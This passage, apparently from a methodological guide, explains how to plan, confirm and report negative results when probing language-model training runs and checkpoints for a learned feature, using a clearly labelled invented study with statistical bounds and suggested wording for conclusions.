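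```
b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) )        δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)
```

where δ is the allowed error rate and n the number of observations. With an error rate of 5%, the half-width is 0.09 after 1,000 interventions but 0.43 after 30 training runs, far too wide for a margin of 0.03. With so few runs, it is better to plan one or two looks. If there are two, running each test at the 2.5% level keeps the total risk at or below 5%.

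### Confirming a first success

Stopping at the first success makes false positives expensive. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, 33 runs without the feature would end the study for no good reason 82% of the time. The researcher should therefore confirm a success before acting on it:

1. **Repeat the result on new data.** Keep the layer, token position, coding, probe class and checkpoint that produced the success. Train a new probe on new stories and score it once on others. If possible, build the new stories differently, because a clue that gives away the answer in the first set could do so again in the second.
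2. **Compare the network with random copies.** The test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* needs 99 copies for a p-value as low as 0.01.
3. **Probe the neighbouring checkpoints.** A success at several checkpoints in a row is more convincing than one at a single checkpoint.

If a false alarm has a 1% chance of passing the first two checks, independently of the first look, the chance of at least one false confirmation in 33 runs falls to about 1.6%.

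The third check needs more care. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares language models trained with and without an initial phase on artificial bracket sequences. In one setting, this phase seemed to improve the result by 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average change over six checkpoints was −0.28. In another, the improvement was 1.31 at the last checkpoint and 4.10 on average. These figures compare training methods and aren't probe scores, but they show how far one checkpoint can be from the average, in either direction. Still, a feature may appear briefly and then fade, so a success that passes the first two checks refutes "never learned" even if the neighbouring checkpoints lack the feature.

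In the invented study, small run 14 seems to have the feature, with a gain of 12 points. On new stories, the same probe design gains only 2 points. The researcher records this as an unconfirmed positive and continues.

Confirmation can also reject a real success. To measure how often this happens, the researcher should put planted features through both the search and the confirmation. Suppose the whole procedure finds 90% of planted features as strong as a 10-point gain. The researcher must then divide the bounds by 0.9, which raises them from 9.5% to 10.6% for small runs and from 63% to 70% for large ones.

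### When there is only one large model

Researchers often cannot repeat a training run. *SPICE* (2026), a study of a method for training language models across many machines, used one seed per setting because of the cost and spent its budget on tuning hyperparameters instead. This is common, and many public models come from a single run. A researcher who finds no feature in such a model should limit the claim to that checkpoint. That narrow claim can be well supported, because the checks on the probe, the data and the headroom still apply. But a single run without the feature only shows, at 95% confidence, that at most 95% of runs of the same recipe would represent it, so any broader conclusion has to rest on indirect evidence.

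#### Smaller models with many runs

Collections of smaller models can reveal how much a feature varies between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) is a good example. It studied how attention heads help resolve ambiguous words, mainly in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. It then applied the same procedure to nine more seeds of the smaller model, at all 154 checkpoints.

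van der Wal and colleagues conclude that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones. Their own models span a factor of 29 in size. A model with 12 billion parameters is larger than the largest of them by another factor of 29, and nothing in their data covers that second step. They mention a set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters and different seeds, which would be much closer in size to today's models, but its checkpoints weren't public.

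Finding the feature in small models is stronger evidence about the large model than failing to find it. If all ten small runs have the feature and the large model seems to lack it, the researcher should suspect the probe, the chosen checkpoint or an unusual run. If all ten lack it, the large model may still have it, since Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models succeeded where some smaller ones failed. Testing several sizes is therefore more informative than testing one. The large model is more likely to lack the feature if gains stay at zero as models grow than if they have begun to rise.

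Seed differences may not carry over to large models either. Fehlauer and colleagues found more lasting disagreement between seeds in small models, so a suite of small models could exaggerate how much the large model's result depended on its seed. Their evidence is about behaviour, though, not probe scores.

#### Partial reinitialisation

A researcher can also give some layers of the large model new random weights and continue training, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. If the feature appears in some of these runs, the existing lower layers don't prevent the model from learning it. If it never appears, the extra training may have been too short or used the wrong data. Zhao's group chose a data mixture that couldn't fully restore the original model's exam performance.

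As a positive control, the researcher should find a feature that the original model has in the layers to be reset, and check that it returns after the extra training. Even if it does, all these runs count as one run for a claim about pretraining, so this is the weakest of the three kinds of indirect evidence.

#### Intermediate checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints are the best evidence of how the large model changed during training. They can show whether the feature appeared and then faded, or whether the probe's score was still rising when training ended. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of several public models, including OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters and Pythia with 12 billion.

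Checkpoint spacing limits what a researcher can find. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Pythia has checkpoints from the first steps and then one every 1,000 steps. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. The error signal that Carmichael found in Pythia was already clear at step 256, so a signal that formed and faded that early would not appear in the TinyLlama or SmolLM3 checkpoints.

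Baherwani's group saved work by using a binary search to find the first checkpoint at which a model had learned the task. They tested the last checkpoint first and searched the earlier ones only if the model had succeeded there. The search takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. It assumes that a model never loses what it has learned, which they confirmed for their tasks. The method is unsuitable for a negative result, because the search would never start if a feature had been learned but had faded by the last checkpoint.

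Failures at twenty checkpoints of one model support the claim that this model never had the feature for long, but the upper bound on how often the training recipe produces the feature stays at 95%.

### Reporting the result

A good report shows which results rest on many runs and which on one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) does this well by giving the number of seeds for each model size, identifying results from a single run, and treating checkpoints as repeated measurements of their run. If a run doesn't reach a given level within its budget, the paper records the tokens used as a lower limit on what the run would have needed. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers state the scope of their claim, the uncertainty and the random baselines they used.

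In the invented study, none of the 33 runs has a confirmed success. At the end of training, the 22 small runs outside the pilot have an average gain of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the upper bound on the true average is 1.7 points. The three large runs have gains of 1, −2 and 4 points, which average 1 point, but with so few runs the upper bound is 6.1.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
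|---|---|
| Scope | Whether a named character is still in the room, in 2,000 test stories, for models trained with this recipe |
| Probe classes | Linear probes and probes with one hidden layer, at every layer, two token positions and two codings |
| Floor | 60%, from word distances and verbs of leaving |
| Ceiling | 90%, estimated with strong classifiers trained on the full text |
| Positive control | Probes found who spoke last in all 33 runs; the whole procedure found 90% of planted features |
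| Runs | 30 small and 3 large, each with its own seed; none discarded; one unconfirmed positive |
| Training length | 100,000 steps, with ten checkpoints probed per run; no run stopped early |
| Sizes | 50 million and 500 million parameters |
| Margin | 3 points for the average gain; 10 points for a single run to count as a success |
| Bound, small models | At most 10.6% of runs learn the feature; average gain at most 1.7 points |
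| Bound, large models | At most 70% of runs learn the feature; average gain at most 6.1 points |

The wording of the conclusion should depend on the evidence. The first four rows below use results from the invented study, and the last two show what the researcher could have written in other circumstances.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| One small checkpoint | "None of our probes recovered the feature from this checkpoint." |
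| All 30 small runs | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 11% of small runs learn the feature within 100,000 steps in a form our probes can find." |
| Equivalence test on 22 small runs | "On these test stories, our probes beat the floor by less than 3 points in the average small run." |
| Three large runs | "None of the three large runs had the feature, but most runs of this size could still learn it." |
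| One confirmed success in a small run | "Small models can learn the feature with this recipe. We don't know how often they do." |
| One large public model and a suite of smaller ones | "We didn't find the feature in this model or in ten smaller ones. Another run of the large model might have it." |

Readers can also use these entries to calculate bounds at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence about the small models, a reader would calculate 1 − 0.01^(1/30), which is 14.2%, and divide it by the detection rate of 0.9. This gives an upper bound of about 16%, so at that confidence level the study can't support the claim that fewer than one in ten small runs learns the feature.
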